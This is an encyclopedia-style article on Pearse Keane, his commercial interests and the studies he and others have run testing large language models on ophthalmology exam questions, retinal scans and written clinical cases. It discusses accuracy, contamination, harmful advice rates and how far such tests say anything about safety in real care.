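# Pearse Keane on evaluating large language models in ophthalmology and medicine

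## Who Pearse Keane is and how language models are tested on medicine

Pearse Keane is an Irish ophthalmologist, a consultant at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and Professor of Artificial Medical Intelligence at the Institute of Ophthalmology of University College London (UCL). He became known for his work on software that reads scans of the retina, and since 2023 he has also co-authored studies that test large language models (LLMs) on eye care. An LLM is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to questions in ordinary language; ChatGPT runs on one. In these studies, researchers have given LLMs examination questions, retinal scans and written patient cases. In one study, they also recorded how ophthalmologists changed their answers after reading a model's. Good results on such tests do not establish that a model would be safe in a clinic, which is harder to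 determine.

### Keane's career and commercial interests

Keane grew up in Dublin, graduated in medicine from University College Dublin in 2002 and did his first eye training in Cork and Waterford. He told Jones (2025) in the interview *The human driving AI in ophthalmology* that optical coherence tomography (OCT), a cross-sectional scan of the retina's layers, was then becoming the dominant theme in eye imaging and "captured my imagination". He started the formal collaboration between Moorfields and Google DeepMind in 2016, according to his biography at ICTER, an eye research centre in Poland. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, has supported him as a Future Leaders Fellow since 2020, according to HDR UK's *Professor Pearse Keane*, and in 2023 he became a Senior Investigator of the National Institute for Health Research. He also directs INSIGHT, a health data research hub at Moorfields.

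The DeepMind collaboration published its first results in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018). The team trained a system on 14,884 OCT scans to decide how urgently a patient needed referral. On 997 further patients, the system was wrong in 5.5% of cases, which was not significantly different from the two best of eight human experts, who were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scans. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023), with Keane as last author, presented RETFound, a model that learned general features of the retina from 1.6 million unlabelled images and that other researchers can adapt to particular diseases.

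Neither system writes prose. The 2018 system chose among four levels of urgency, and the researchers could check each choice against what the patient's records eventually showed. An LLM may return a paragraph or a whole treatment plan, and deciding what counts as a correct answer takes some work.

In *Pearse Keane* (2026), an entry in The Ophthalmologist's Power List, Keane says his team refined and validated the algorithm from the DeepMind years, and that he co-founded a company, Cascader, to bring it closer to patients. Cascader is starting with diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina.

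He declares his stake in Cascader in his papers, along with a good many other interests. Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, list the following for him:

- equity in Cascader and Big Picture Medical
- consultancy for insitro, Retina Consultants of America, Roche, Boehringer Ingelheim and Bitfount
- speaker fees from Zeiss, Thea, Apellis and Roche
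- grant funding from Roche, and travel support from Bayer and Roche
- attendance at advisory boards for Topcon, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim and Roche

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the list. Both papers report no funding for the work itself, but both acknowledge support for Keane from his fellowship, Moorfields Eye Charity and an Alcon Research Institute award.

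None of the companies on that list built the models tested in those two papers. The ties are closer in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), which tested a Google model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and the paper lists twelve of its authors as Alphabet employees. Cascader is most relevant to tests with retinal scans, because a general-purpose model that read OCT scans well could compete with the company's products.

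### Who did the work

Other people lead most of the language-model studies. Fares Antaki, an ophthalmologist with posts at the University of Montreal and the Cleveland Clinic, appears repeatedly, and he began this work without Keane. Antaki and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in Ophthalmology*, gave ChatGPT two sets of 260 multiple-choice questions like those trainee eye doctors in North America use to prepare for their yearly examination. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, which let the researchers use its questions, described them as a University of Montreal team. Keane co-authored later work, including the test of GPT-4.

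Antaki, Chopra and Keane asked Google's Gemini Pro to read retinal scans. In *An updated analysis of large language model performance on ophthalmology speciality examinations*, Abbas, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested six models on sample questions from the FRCOphth, the fellowship examination of the Royal College of Ophthalmologists.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Keane's place among the authors |
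|---|---|---|
| Antaki and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT on examination questions | Not an author |
| Antaki and colleagues | Gemini Pro on retinal scans | Last of 3 |
| Antaki and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 on examination questions | 11th of 14 |
| Sevgi and colleagues, 2025 | Ophthalmologists working with a Google model | 28th of 29, and a corresponding author |
| Abbas and colleagues, 2026 | Six models on FRCOphth questions | Last of 6 |
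| Misaghi and colleagues, 2026 | Single models and groups of models on written cases | 6th of 13 |

In medical papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. By that convention, Keane was the senior figure on the scan study and the FRCOphth study, and close to it on the one with Google. His sixth place on the paper by Misaghi and colleagues doesn't show how much he contributed, because everyone between the first author and the last, Antaki, is listed alphabetically.

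### How a language model arrives at an answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts the next token in a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Over billions of passages, the model learns a great deal of medicine, because facts about glaucoma help it predict the next word of a textbook chapter on glaucoma. Developers usually train the model further on human ratings so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. To answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

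No step in that loop looks up the answer. The same process produces right and wrong doses in equally good English, and the training text mixes current guidance with old guidance and one country's rules with another's. The model can therefore hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the material it received. *Large language models in ophthalmology* (Naleer and Naleer, 2026) describes a specialist trainee in a late-running glaucoma clinic who has GPT-4 draft a letter to a patient about a new target for eye pressure. The letter is warm and clear, but it cites a treatment threshold two points below the current guidance from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, and the trainee sends it unchecked. The case is an illustration in a comment article and doesn't measure how often such letters are sent, but it shows that an error can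 be dangerous because the wording gives a hurried reader no reason to check it.

According to the review *The Role of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025), models that take images as well as text may also reach the right classification but support it with a wrong or invented account of what the image shows. A test that marks only the final choice would miss this error.

Some systems do look things up. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), the Google model in the study by Sevgi and colleagues, drafts an answer, searches the web, compares the draft with the results and then revises it. This may catch errors, though the same model writes both the draft and the critique.

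A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, and researchers differ in how much they put into it. For the GPT-5 study, Antaki and colleagues told the models to answer with a single capital letter from A to D and a one-sentence justification, while Abbas and colleagues entered the questions into the ordinary chat interfaces with no further instruction. Both teams used zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples. Antaki and colleagues chose this approach because it comes closest to how people sit an examination.

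Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the first about 97% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. Lowering the temperature therefore makes answers more repeatable, but no temperature guarantees that they are true. If a wrong token has the highest score, the model will reliably repeat the wrong answer at a low temperature.

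Misaghi and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 1.0 and collected one answer per model for each case, so some answers might well differ on a second run. Other research teams do not report the temperature, and *The Role of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* points out that this makes their results hard to replicate.

Reasoning models produce intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI lets users adjust the amount through a setting called reasoning effort, which had four levels in GPT-5: minimal, low, medium and high. More working costs more and takes longer, but it may help on hard questions. In the GPT-5 study, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 77.3% at low effort to 83.1% at high effort. "GPT-5" in a headline can therefore refer to quite different configurations. Antaki and colleagues counted twelve, covering three model sizes at four effort levels, whereas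 Abbas and colleagues used whichever configuration the chat interface supplied by default.

### Five kinds of test

Researchers have five main ways of testing an LLM on medicine. From the furthest from real care to the closest, they are:

1. Multiple-choice questions, which measure whether the model picks the option that the examiners hold to be correct.
2. Image reading, which measures whether a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text and answers in text) can find the signs of disease in a scan and draw the right conclusion from them.
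3. Open-ended written cases, or clinical vignettes, which measure whether the model can produce a diagnosis and a plan when nobody supplies the options.
4. Studies of clinicians using a model, which measure how doctors' own decisions change once they have seen its output.
5. Trials with patients, which measure what happens to people when a model plays a part in their care.

The right answer gets harder to specify further down this list. Researchers call the answer they treat as correct the ground truth. For a multiple-choice question, it is a letter in an answer key, and a short script can mark the responses. For a scan, it is usually an expert's label. For a vignette, it may be a page of prose. In the study by Sevgi and colleagues, five ophthalmologists wrote 100 cases and, for each, a free-text account of the likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the management. Two good doctors could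 write different accounts of the same case. Marking also requires comparing every answer with that account. Misaghi and colleagues, who reused the 100 cases and had 1,500 answers to mark, used another language model for this, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge.

A vignette still differs considerably from a consultation, because the history has already been taken, the eye has been examined, and the case is written to lead to one diagnosis. A model that does well has shown that it can reason from findings that a competent person has collected and written down. This is more than a multiple-choice test can show, but clinical work requires more.

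A model's high score on one kind of medical test is weak evidence of how it will do on another, and tests closer to patient care are not necessarily harder for models. Reading a single scan is a narrower task than managing a written case, yet models have often done worse at it. Wang, Lin and Yang (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding* and found that models were generally more reliable at extracting structured data from examination reports and at constrained calculations than at open-ended image interpretation, diagnosis from several kinds of data or treatment planning.

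Most of the research is far removed from patient care. Sevgi and colleagues cite a scoping review of eye care which found that studies had largely focused on examination-style questions and patient education. Cost and speed probably explain much of this. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Antaki and colleagues tested it on 260 questions that same month, without having to recruit patients or seek ethics approval. A trial requires both, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results are available.

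The GPT-5 study, the FRCOphth study, the written-case study by Misaghi and colleagues and the AMIE study did not test LLMs with real patients. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that a trial in eye care could use as its template a large study in primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians who had support from an LLM made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

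## What examination questions show

Keane has co-authored three studies that tested LLMs on examination questions: one on GPT-4 in 2023, one on GPT-5 in August 2025, and one on six models from five companies in January 2026. Over that period, the best models went from roughly matching human candidates to making so few mistakes that one or two questions, or an error in the answer key, can change their ranking.

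### GPT-4 against past candidates

Antaki, Milad and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 two sets of 260 multiple-choice questions. One set came from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's Basic and Clinical Science Course (BCSC) and the other from OphthoQuestions, a question bank. Keane was joint senior author of the paper, *Capabilities of GPT-4 in ophthalmology*, and helped design the study.

The team tested GPT-4 at several temperatures, and it answered the most questions correctly at 0.3. At that setting it scored 75.8% on the BCSC questions, compared with 73.3% for past human candidates, and 70.0% on OphthoQuestions, compared with their 63.0%. The BCSC lead amounts to six or seven questions, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.55 for BCSC and p = 0.09 for OphthoQuestions).

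GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was much larger, at 18.3 percentage points across both question sets. GPT-3.5 had scored 55.8% on the same BCSC questions. GPT-4's accuracy still varied with the examination section, the difficulty of the question and whether the question tested recall or reasoning. Human graders who looked at a subset of the answers preferred those generated at a temperature above 0.

### GPT-5 near the top of the scale

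In August 2025, Antaki and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same 260 BCSC questions, 20 text-only questions from each of 13 subspecialties. GPT-3.5 had previously got 115 wrong, and GPT-4 had got 63 wrong. In the new test, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, got 35 wrong, and the company's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, got 19 and 11 wrong. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got nine wrong, scoring 96.5% compared with 95.8% for o3.

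GPT-5 answered two more questions correctly than o3, a difference far from significant (P = 0.87). The team ran each configuration only once, so a second run might well have reversed the order. Their pilot shows how unstable small differences are. On a sample of 26 questions, GPT-5 got all of them right at low effort and 24 at high effort, but on the full set it scored higher at high effort.

The paper also describes GPT-5 as "1.66x stronger" than o3, which sounds like a much bigger lead. The figure comes from a Bradley-Terry model, a way of ranking competitors that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It compares two models question by question, counts a win when one is right and the other wrong, and ignores the question otherwise. Each model $i$ then gets a positive number $\pi_i$, its skill, such that

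$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

GPT-5 at high effort had a skill of 0.270 and o3 had 0.163, a ratio of 1.66. By the formula, GPT-5 should therefore win about 62% of the questions that exactly one of the two answers correctly. There were at most 20 such questions, because GPT-5 made nine errors and o3 made eleven, and there were fewer if both models missed some of the same ones. Five wins to three would give almost the same ratio. The 95% intervals are also very wide, from 0.118 to 0.670 for GPT-5 and from 0.055 to 0.420 for o3. Across all the questions, GPT-5 was less than 1% more likely than o3 to answer correctly.

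#### Marking the explanations

Antaki and colleagues also compared the one-sentence justifications from GPT-5, o3, o1 and GPT-4o, using another OpenAI model, o4-mini, as the marker, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. For each comparison, they gave o4-mini the question, the explanation by the BCSC's experts, and two justifications without the models' names. They told it to pick out two to four important facts from the experts' explanation and choose the justification that matched those facts better, or declare a tie. It was to treat a wrong mechanism or a major contradiction as fatal. Six pairings of models on 260 questions made 1,560 comparisons.

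One question asked what a surgeon should do when uveal tissue, the pigmented layer that includes the iris, bulges through a wound in the eye. According to the experts' explanation, the surgeon should put it back and cut away only dead or contaminated tissue. GPT-5 gave that answer, GPT-4o recommended cutting the tissue out, and the judge correctly preferred GPT-5. Across all comparisons, GPT-5 again ranked first, but it was only 1.11 times as strong as o3. Both were more than twice as strong as GPT-4o.

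Automatic judges can favour longer answers, or whichever answer comes first. The team limited these biases by restricting each answer to one sentence and randomising the order. However, they did not report how often human ophthalmologists would have agreed with the judge, and the same company made the judge and all four models it compared. Answers also scored higher for agreeing with the reference explanation, so any mistake in the reference would make the scores less accurate.

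#### What the extra accuracy costs

The team calculated the cost of each configuration from the tokens it used and OpenAI's prices at the time. They then looked for Pareto-efficient configurations, meaning those for which no alternative was both cheaper and more accurate. GPT-5 cost about 1.2 cents a question at high effort and 0.2 cents at low effort, and it answered four more of the 260 questions correctly at high effort.

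Antaki and colleagues judged GPT-5-mini at low effort the best compromise, with a score of 92.7% for less than a tenth of a cent a question. They suggest that it may suit patient triage or live chatbots, where speed matters, but the data don't establish this. GPT-5-mini made 19 errors, compared with nine for the most accurate configuration. Saving a cent would not be worth it if one of the additional errors sent an urgent patient home, and multiple-choice scores don't show whether that would happen.

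#### Too few errors to learn from

When models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which model is better, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. The interesting questions in the BCSC set are now the nine that GPT-5 missed at high effort. Six required the model to interpret data or manage a patient, and three mainly tested recall.

Two of the nine came from a group of questions that the researchers had labelled easy based on how human test-takers had done. That group contained only nine questions, so the result could be chance, but every configuration in the main analysis did worse on it than on the questions labelled difficult. A model may make mistakes where a doctor would not expect them, which would make them harder to catch.

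Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since replaced all those tested in these studies. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models fall short of the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### Six models on the FRCOphth questions

Abbas and colleagues used 50 sample questions from Part One of the FRCOphth, which covers basic science, and 43 from Part Two, which covers clinical work. They treated the College's official answers as correct. *Comparative analysis of large language models in the Royal College of Ophthalmologists fellowship exams* (Raimondi, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2023) had tested an earlier generation of chatbots on the text-only questions from the same exam papers, so the two sets of scores can be compared.

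| Model | Year of test | Part One | Part Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2023 | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| Google Bard | 2023 | 62.6% | 51.9% |
| Bing Chat | 2023 | 78.9% | 82.9% |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 2023 | not tested | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 2025 | 94.0% | 74.4% |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 92.0% | 88.4% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 2025 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2025 | 90.0% | 86.0% |
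| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | 82.0% | 83.7% |

Abbas and colleagues estimate the typical gain since 2023 at 27.2 percentage points on Part One and 17.1 on Part Two. Both gains are statistically significant, but there are so few models to compare that the 95% interval for Part Two runs from 0.8 to 38.8 points.

The best models improved much less on the clinical questions than typical models did. Raimondi and colleagues also tried different prompts on ChatGPT-4.0, such as asking it to answer as a pharmacist or a statistician, and it reached 88.4% on Part Two, or 38 of 43 questions. Two years later, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 39 right. Trying several prompts can inflate a model's score, but most of the progress on Part Two seems to have come from weaker models catching up.

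Abbas and colleagues point out that most of the 2025 models beat the top human candidates, who scored 85.0% on Part One and 84.2% on Part Two. Those candidates sat real examinations in April 2025 and December 2024, with different questions, so we don't know how they would have scored on the sample papers. The margins are also small. One Part Two question is worth 2.3 percentage points, and ChatGPT 5 would have fallen below the top candidate with one more mistake. Even Gemini's score of 39 out of 43 has a standard 95% interval of about 78% to 96%, which includes the scores of every other 2025 model except Claude.

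ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5 performed almost identically on these papers, although GPT-5 at high effort had scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on the BCSC questions. The most likely explanation is that Abbas and colleagues used the chat interface's default configuration. The FRCOphth papers may also be too short to show the difference.

One question included an optical cross, a diagram of a lens's power in two perpendicular directions. The models had to convert it into a spectacle prescription, and four of the six answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3 worked out the right prescription but picked the wrong option, and it scored zero, as did Claude, which got the axis wrong. Abbas and colleagues interpreted Claude's error as a weakness in spatial reasoning.

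### Two questions that all six models got "wrong"

On two Part Two questions, all six models chose the same answer, but it differed from the answer key. Abbas and colleagues asked consultants in the relevant subspecialty to answer these questions without seeing the models' output and then to assess the models' reasoning.

The first concerned retinal dialysis, a tear in which the retina comes away at its front edge. Fluid can then get behind the retina and lift it off the wall of the eye. If the detachment spreads as far as the macula, the patient loses central vision. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Part 2 FRCOphth Written Sample MCQs* (2016) asks which statement is most likely to be correct for a patient with symptoms, and offers four:

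- other signs of blunt injury to the eye are usually present
- the detachment has generally lasted a week or less
- the macula is likely to be detached
- the tear is most commonly in the lower part of the retina, on the side nearer the nose

The official answer is the third, but all six models chose the first, and the consultant, a specialist in retinal surgery, agreed with them. The consultant explained that patients may notice a gap in their field of vision but usually come to hospital before the macula detaches. If that is right, every model lost 2.3 points for a better answer than the official one, and Gemini should have scored 40 out of 43. One consultant's opinion is not conclusive, but it shows that some of the last few "errors" on a test like this may be the examiners' mistakes.

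In the second question, the answer key was right, and the models made a mistake that could have led a patient to lose her sight. A 60-year-old woman with a family history of glaucoma has worsening vision in her left eye and an arc-shaped gap in that eye's visual field. The pressure in both eyes is 25 mmHg, a little above the usual upper limit of 21. Her acuity is 6/9 in the right eye and 6/18 in the left, which means her left eye can read at 6 metres what a normal eye can read at 18. The left eye also has mild optic atrophy, a loss of fibres in the nerve from the eye to the brain.

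The family history, the pressure inside the eye and the shape of the gap all suggest glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, often when that pressure is too high. All six models therefore chose latanoprost, an eye drop that lowers the pressure. The official answer was an MRI scan of the brain and the orbit, the bony socket of the eye.

The scan is warranted because two findings don't fit glaucoma well. The pressure is the same in both eyes, so pressure alone does not explain why the left eye is so much worse. Glaucoma also tends to spare central vision until late, but this patient has already lost some of it with only mild atrophy. A tumour or other mass pressing on the left optic nerve could explain both findings. Eye drops would not treat the mass, and they might reassure everyone while the nerve damage continued.

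Two glaucoma consultants called the models' reasoning superficial. They cited the loss of acuity with optic atrophy, the difference between the eyes and the absence of matching damage to the retinal nerve fibre layer, which carries signals from the retina into the optic nerve. The printed question does not mention that layer, so the last point relies on an omission. The question does include the other two findings, but all six models missed their significance. Abbas and colleagues call this premature diagnostic closure, which means settling on the first diagnosis that fits and looking no further.

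The format makes the mistake look a little worse than it might be in practice. A doctor could start the drops and order the scan on the same afternoon, but the models had to choose one. Even so, an average score is a poor measure of safety, because the question about the scan counts for as much as one about which test of depth perception uses polarised light. A model could score 97.7% on this exam paper and still fail to send the one patient with a tumour for a scan. Because all six models made the same mistake, asking a second one to check the first would not have helped. Abbas and colleagues conclude that researchers should study models with a clinician reviewing their output.

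### Doctors on the same paper

The comparisons with humans so far have used figures from past candidates. In *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, a study Keane was not involved in, Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave ten doctors and the models the same 87 questions from a revision textbook for the clinical part of the FRCOphth. The doctors answered without books or the internet.

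GPT-4 scored 69%. The five expert ophthalmologists ranged from 64% to 90%, the three trainees from 66% to 72%, and two junior doctors with no training in the specialty got 41% and 44%. The abstract gives lower percentages for the trainees because it mistakenly prints their raw marks as percentages. GPT-4 did significantly worse than two of the experts and not significantly differently from the other three.

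The 26-point gap between the best and worst expert is the most useful result, because it shows how much a model's relative performance depends on which person it is compared with. All the experts had passed the real examination, yet one scored below every trainee on this test. The score is therefore not a good measure of clinical skill, since either some competent specialists forget much of what they learned for the examination, or the test measures things they don't need every day.

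The study also found errors that an average score doesn't show. All four models in the comparison failed the same nine questions, and all five experts got three of those right.

Rocha, Chong and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer models in *Performance of foundation models vs physicians in textual and multimodal ophthalmological questions*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7% on text questions, about the same as the experts and nine points above the trainees. This is better evidence for "expert level" than a comparison with candidates who answered different questions, but it still covers only examination performance. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Part 2 Written FRCOphth Exam* page describes the exam as a test of theoretical knowledge and the fellowship as "necessary but insufficient" for completing specialty training. A trainee who passes has also spent years treating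 patients under supervision.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

A model may answer a question correctly because the question and its answer were in its training data. This is called data contamination, and it can inflate a score without any gain in medical ability.

Antaki and colleagues took more care than most to keep their test questions out of the models' training data. The BCSC questions are behind a paywall. For the first ChatGPT study, the researchers asked OpenAI to delete their data, and the company confirmed in writing that it would not train on them. For GPT-4, they used the API, whose inputs OpenAI does not use for training. They accept that the questions could still leak through their own repeated tests or other researchers' use of the same material.

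The FRCOphth questions had no such protection. According to the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Part 2 FRCOphth Written candidate tips* (2020), its examinations committee agreed to release samples in February 2016. The answers appear directly below the questions. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the risk and add that the companies do not disclose their training data, so the same doubt applies to every public test.

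Scores on less accessible questions give some idea of the size of the problem. In the table, the public scores for the first two models come from Raimondi and colleagues, and those for the last two come from Abbas and colleagues. The offline scores come from Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, who gave the first two models 347 questions from a textbook that is not freely available online, and from Rocha and colleagues, whose offline questions came from a revision textbook.

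| Model | Public Part Two samples | Offline textbook questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 48.4% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.1% | 61.7% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 69.9% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.7% | 63.2% | 20.5 |

The three stronger models scored 17 to 21 points higher on the questions that anyone can download. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would easier questions, and none of these studies tested doctors on the public samples to check whether they were easier. GPT-3.5 scored about the same on both sets, which is weak evidence that the public questions were not easier.

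However, all six models in the FRCOphth study contradicted the published key on retinal dialysis and on the MRI scan, so they were not simply reciting answers from the College's website on those two questions. Contamination probably accounts for part of the gap, but these data cannot show how much. The public FRCOphth scores are therefore best read as an upper limit on what the models would achieve on an unseen paper.

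## Tests on retinal scans and written patient cases

Written exam questions usually describe what the eye looks like, but in a clinic somebody has to read the scan first. In 2023, Keane and two colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could do that. In a more recent study, he and his co-authors gave twelve models written patient cases and checked whether the diagnoses were right and whether the advice could harm someone.

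### Fifty scans in 2023

In December 2023, Antaki, Chopra and Keane tested Google's Gemini Pro on OCT scans from 50 people. Some had healthy eyes, and the rest had one of four macular diseases. The researchers compared the model's answers with expert labels for ten signs of disease, such as fluid under the retina, and for the referral and treatment each patient needed.

Gemini Pro named the right condition for 17 of the 50 people (34%). On the individual signs, its mean F1 score was 10.7%. The F1 score combines precision, which is the share of a model's reported findings that are really there, with recall, which is the share of the real findings that it reports:

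$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In an invented example, 10 of 50 scans show fluid under the retina. A model reports fluid on eight scans and is right about two of them. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 20% and its F1 score is about 22%. Its accuracy, the share of all scans it classifies correctly, is 72%, because most of the scans have no fluid and the model usually reports none. A model that never reported fluid would be useless, but it would have an accuracy of 80% and an F1 score of zero.

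Gemini Pro got a measurable F1 score on only four of the ten signs, from 20.0% for fluid under the retina to 36.4% for a macular hole. Its mean across all ten was 10.7%, which implies that the other six counted as zero. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for macular hole runs from 0 to 71.4%, but the upper end of the interval for the mean is only 19.2%.

The referral advice was right for 28 patients, too cautious for 10 and not cautious enough for 12 (24%). Those 12 might have waited for care they needed soon.

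Even so, Gemini Pro rarely contradicted itself. The researchers judged its referral advice consistent in 48 of 50 cases and its treatment advice in 48 of 49. This fits the way an LLM generates text, since after describing a retina as healthy it is likely to continue with "no referral" and "no treatment", whatever the scan shows. A doctor who read only the text would find the advice sensible even when the description of the eye was wrong.

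### Newer models on eye images

General-purpose models have become much better at reading scans, but they still make errors that a specialist would not. Savaş and Baş (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.2 for single B-scan macular OCT classification and triage*, put 360 scans to ChatGPT-5.2 and to an ophthalmologist. Each scan belonged to one of four equal groups:

- a normal macula
- swelling caused by diabetes
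- drusen, which are deposits under the retina and often an early sign of macular degeneration
- abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina, which can destroy central vision without prompt treatment

ChatGPT-5.2 classified 76.9% of the scans correctly, and the ophthalmologist classified 98.1% correctly. A retina specialist then judged the model's advice on urgency appropriate for 77.2% of the scans and the ophthalmologist's advice appropriate for 98.1%. The model classified nearly all the scans with diabetic swelling correctly, but it called 36 of the 90 drusen scans normal and recognised abnormal vessels on only 53 of the 90 scans that showed them. Delay matters most for scans with abnormal vessels, and the specialist considered the model's advice inappropriate for 33 of them.

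Savaş and Baş suggest that a single slice through the retina may not contain enough information, because clinicians normally look at many. But the ophthalmologist had the same single slices, so this can't be the main explanation. The images have also been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

*Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tested six models on 226 multiple-choice questions from a teaching website. All six did worse when they had to interpret an image. ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking scored 86.7% on questions without images and 72.8% on those with them. Gemini 3 had the highest score on image questions, at 74.2%. All eight questions that every model got wrong required an image. The gap may have been wider a year or two earlier, when Rocha and colleagues found that Claude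 3.5 Sonnet scored 47.5% on questions with images or other non-text material, 30 points below its score on text questions.

Gu and colleagues also asked each question three times, and for about 40% of the questions, a model gave a different answer on one of the attempts. Comparing the models' answers helped but was not reliable. When at least four of the six models agreed on an image question, they were still wrong in 15 of 116 cases.

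In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?*, Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models to find out where in the process they go wrong. They wrote 10,076 four-option questions with the help of GPT-4o and had experts check them. The best score was 75.8% on questions about what is visible in the scan, but 42.9% on questions about diagnosis, severity, treatment and follow-up. Models averaged 7.8% when the right diagnosis was glaucoma and 2.5% when it was a blocked retinal vein. Guessing would give 25%, so the models must have been systematically choosing other diseases.

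A model can also answer correctly without being able to locate the evidence. Fecso, Morano and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked 27 openly available models to draw boxes around 13 kinds of finding. The best model had an F1 score of 23.7%. About half of its boxes were right (47.9% precision), but it missed roughly five findings in six (16.5% recall). Yet when asked only whether a finding was present, models scored up to 73%, where guessing gives 50%. A model that Fecso and colleagues trained on OCT scans reached an F1 score of 33.9%. These scores are not comparable with Gemini Pro's 10.7%, because Gemini Pro did not have to locate anything.

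Fu and colleagues and Fecso and colleagues mostly tested small, fast or open models, so the strongest current models would probably do better, though it is unclear by how much. Larger models in these tests did not improve evenly across tasks.

### Twelve models and three councils

Models do better when a person has already described the findings in words. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly diagnosed 80% to 87.5% of 40 written cases of eye emergencies.

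Misaghi and colleagues used a larger set, the 100 vignettes from the AMIE study. They tested twelve models in three groups of four: expensive flagship models, faster and cheaper commercial models, and open-source models. They also made each group into a "council" that answered every case together, in three steps:

1. Each of the four models read the case on its own and gave a diagnosis, four alternatives and five management steps.
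2. Each model received all four answers without the names of their authors, wrote down their strengths and weaknesses, and ranked them. Its own answer was among them.
3. One model, the chair, received the case, the four answers and the four reviews, and wrote a single final answer.

Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in any council, then graded every answer against the one ophthalmologists had written. It counted an answer as harmful if following it could plausibly hurt the patient.

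| Group | Correct diagnosis, members' average | Correct diagnosis, council | Harmful, members' average | Harmful, council | Harmful, safest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Fast | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% | 9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Open-source | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% | 28% (Kimi K2) |

Flagship models on their own got the diagnosis wrong in about 9 of 100 answers, but the judge rated 22.5 of 100 harmful. Even if every wrong diagnosis was harmful, at least 13 of 100 answers had the right diagnosis and still contained advice that could hurt the patient. This is the most important figure for safety, though the table doesn't show it directly. In an example from the marking instructions, a model suspects giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden blindness, but doesn't recommend urgent steroids.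 That answer would get full marks on a test that marked only the diagnosis.

#### Are councils really safer?

The councils were clearly safer than the average of their members. But a hospital would not choose a model at random, and the advantage mostly disappears when the councils are compared with their best member. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in 9 cases and its council in 16, a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.2 Pro also did slightly better than its council, but only one of the two gave a harmful answer in just five cases, too few to settle which is safer. The harmful answer was the council's in four of those cases and GPT-5.2 Pro's in one.

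Choosing the best member after seeing the results overstates its performance. However, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the two GPT-5.2 models were the safest in their groups according to both judges. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker models may dilute a strong model's answer. They see more use for councils in places that rely on cheap or open-source models, for example because patient data must stay on site.

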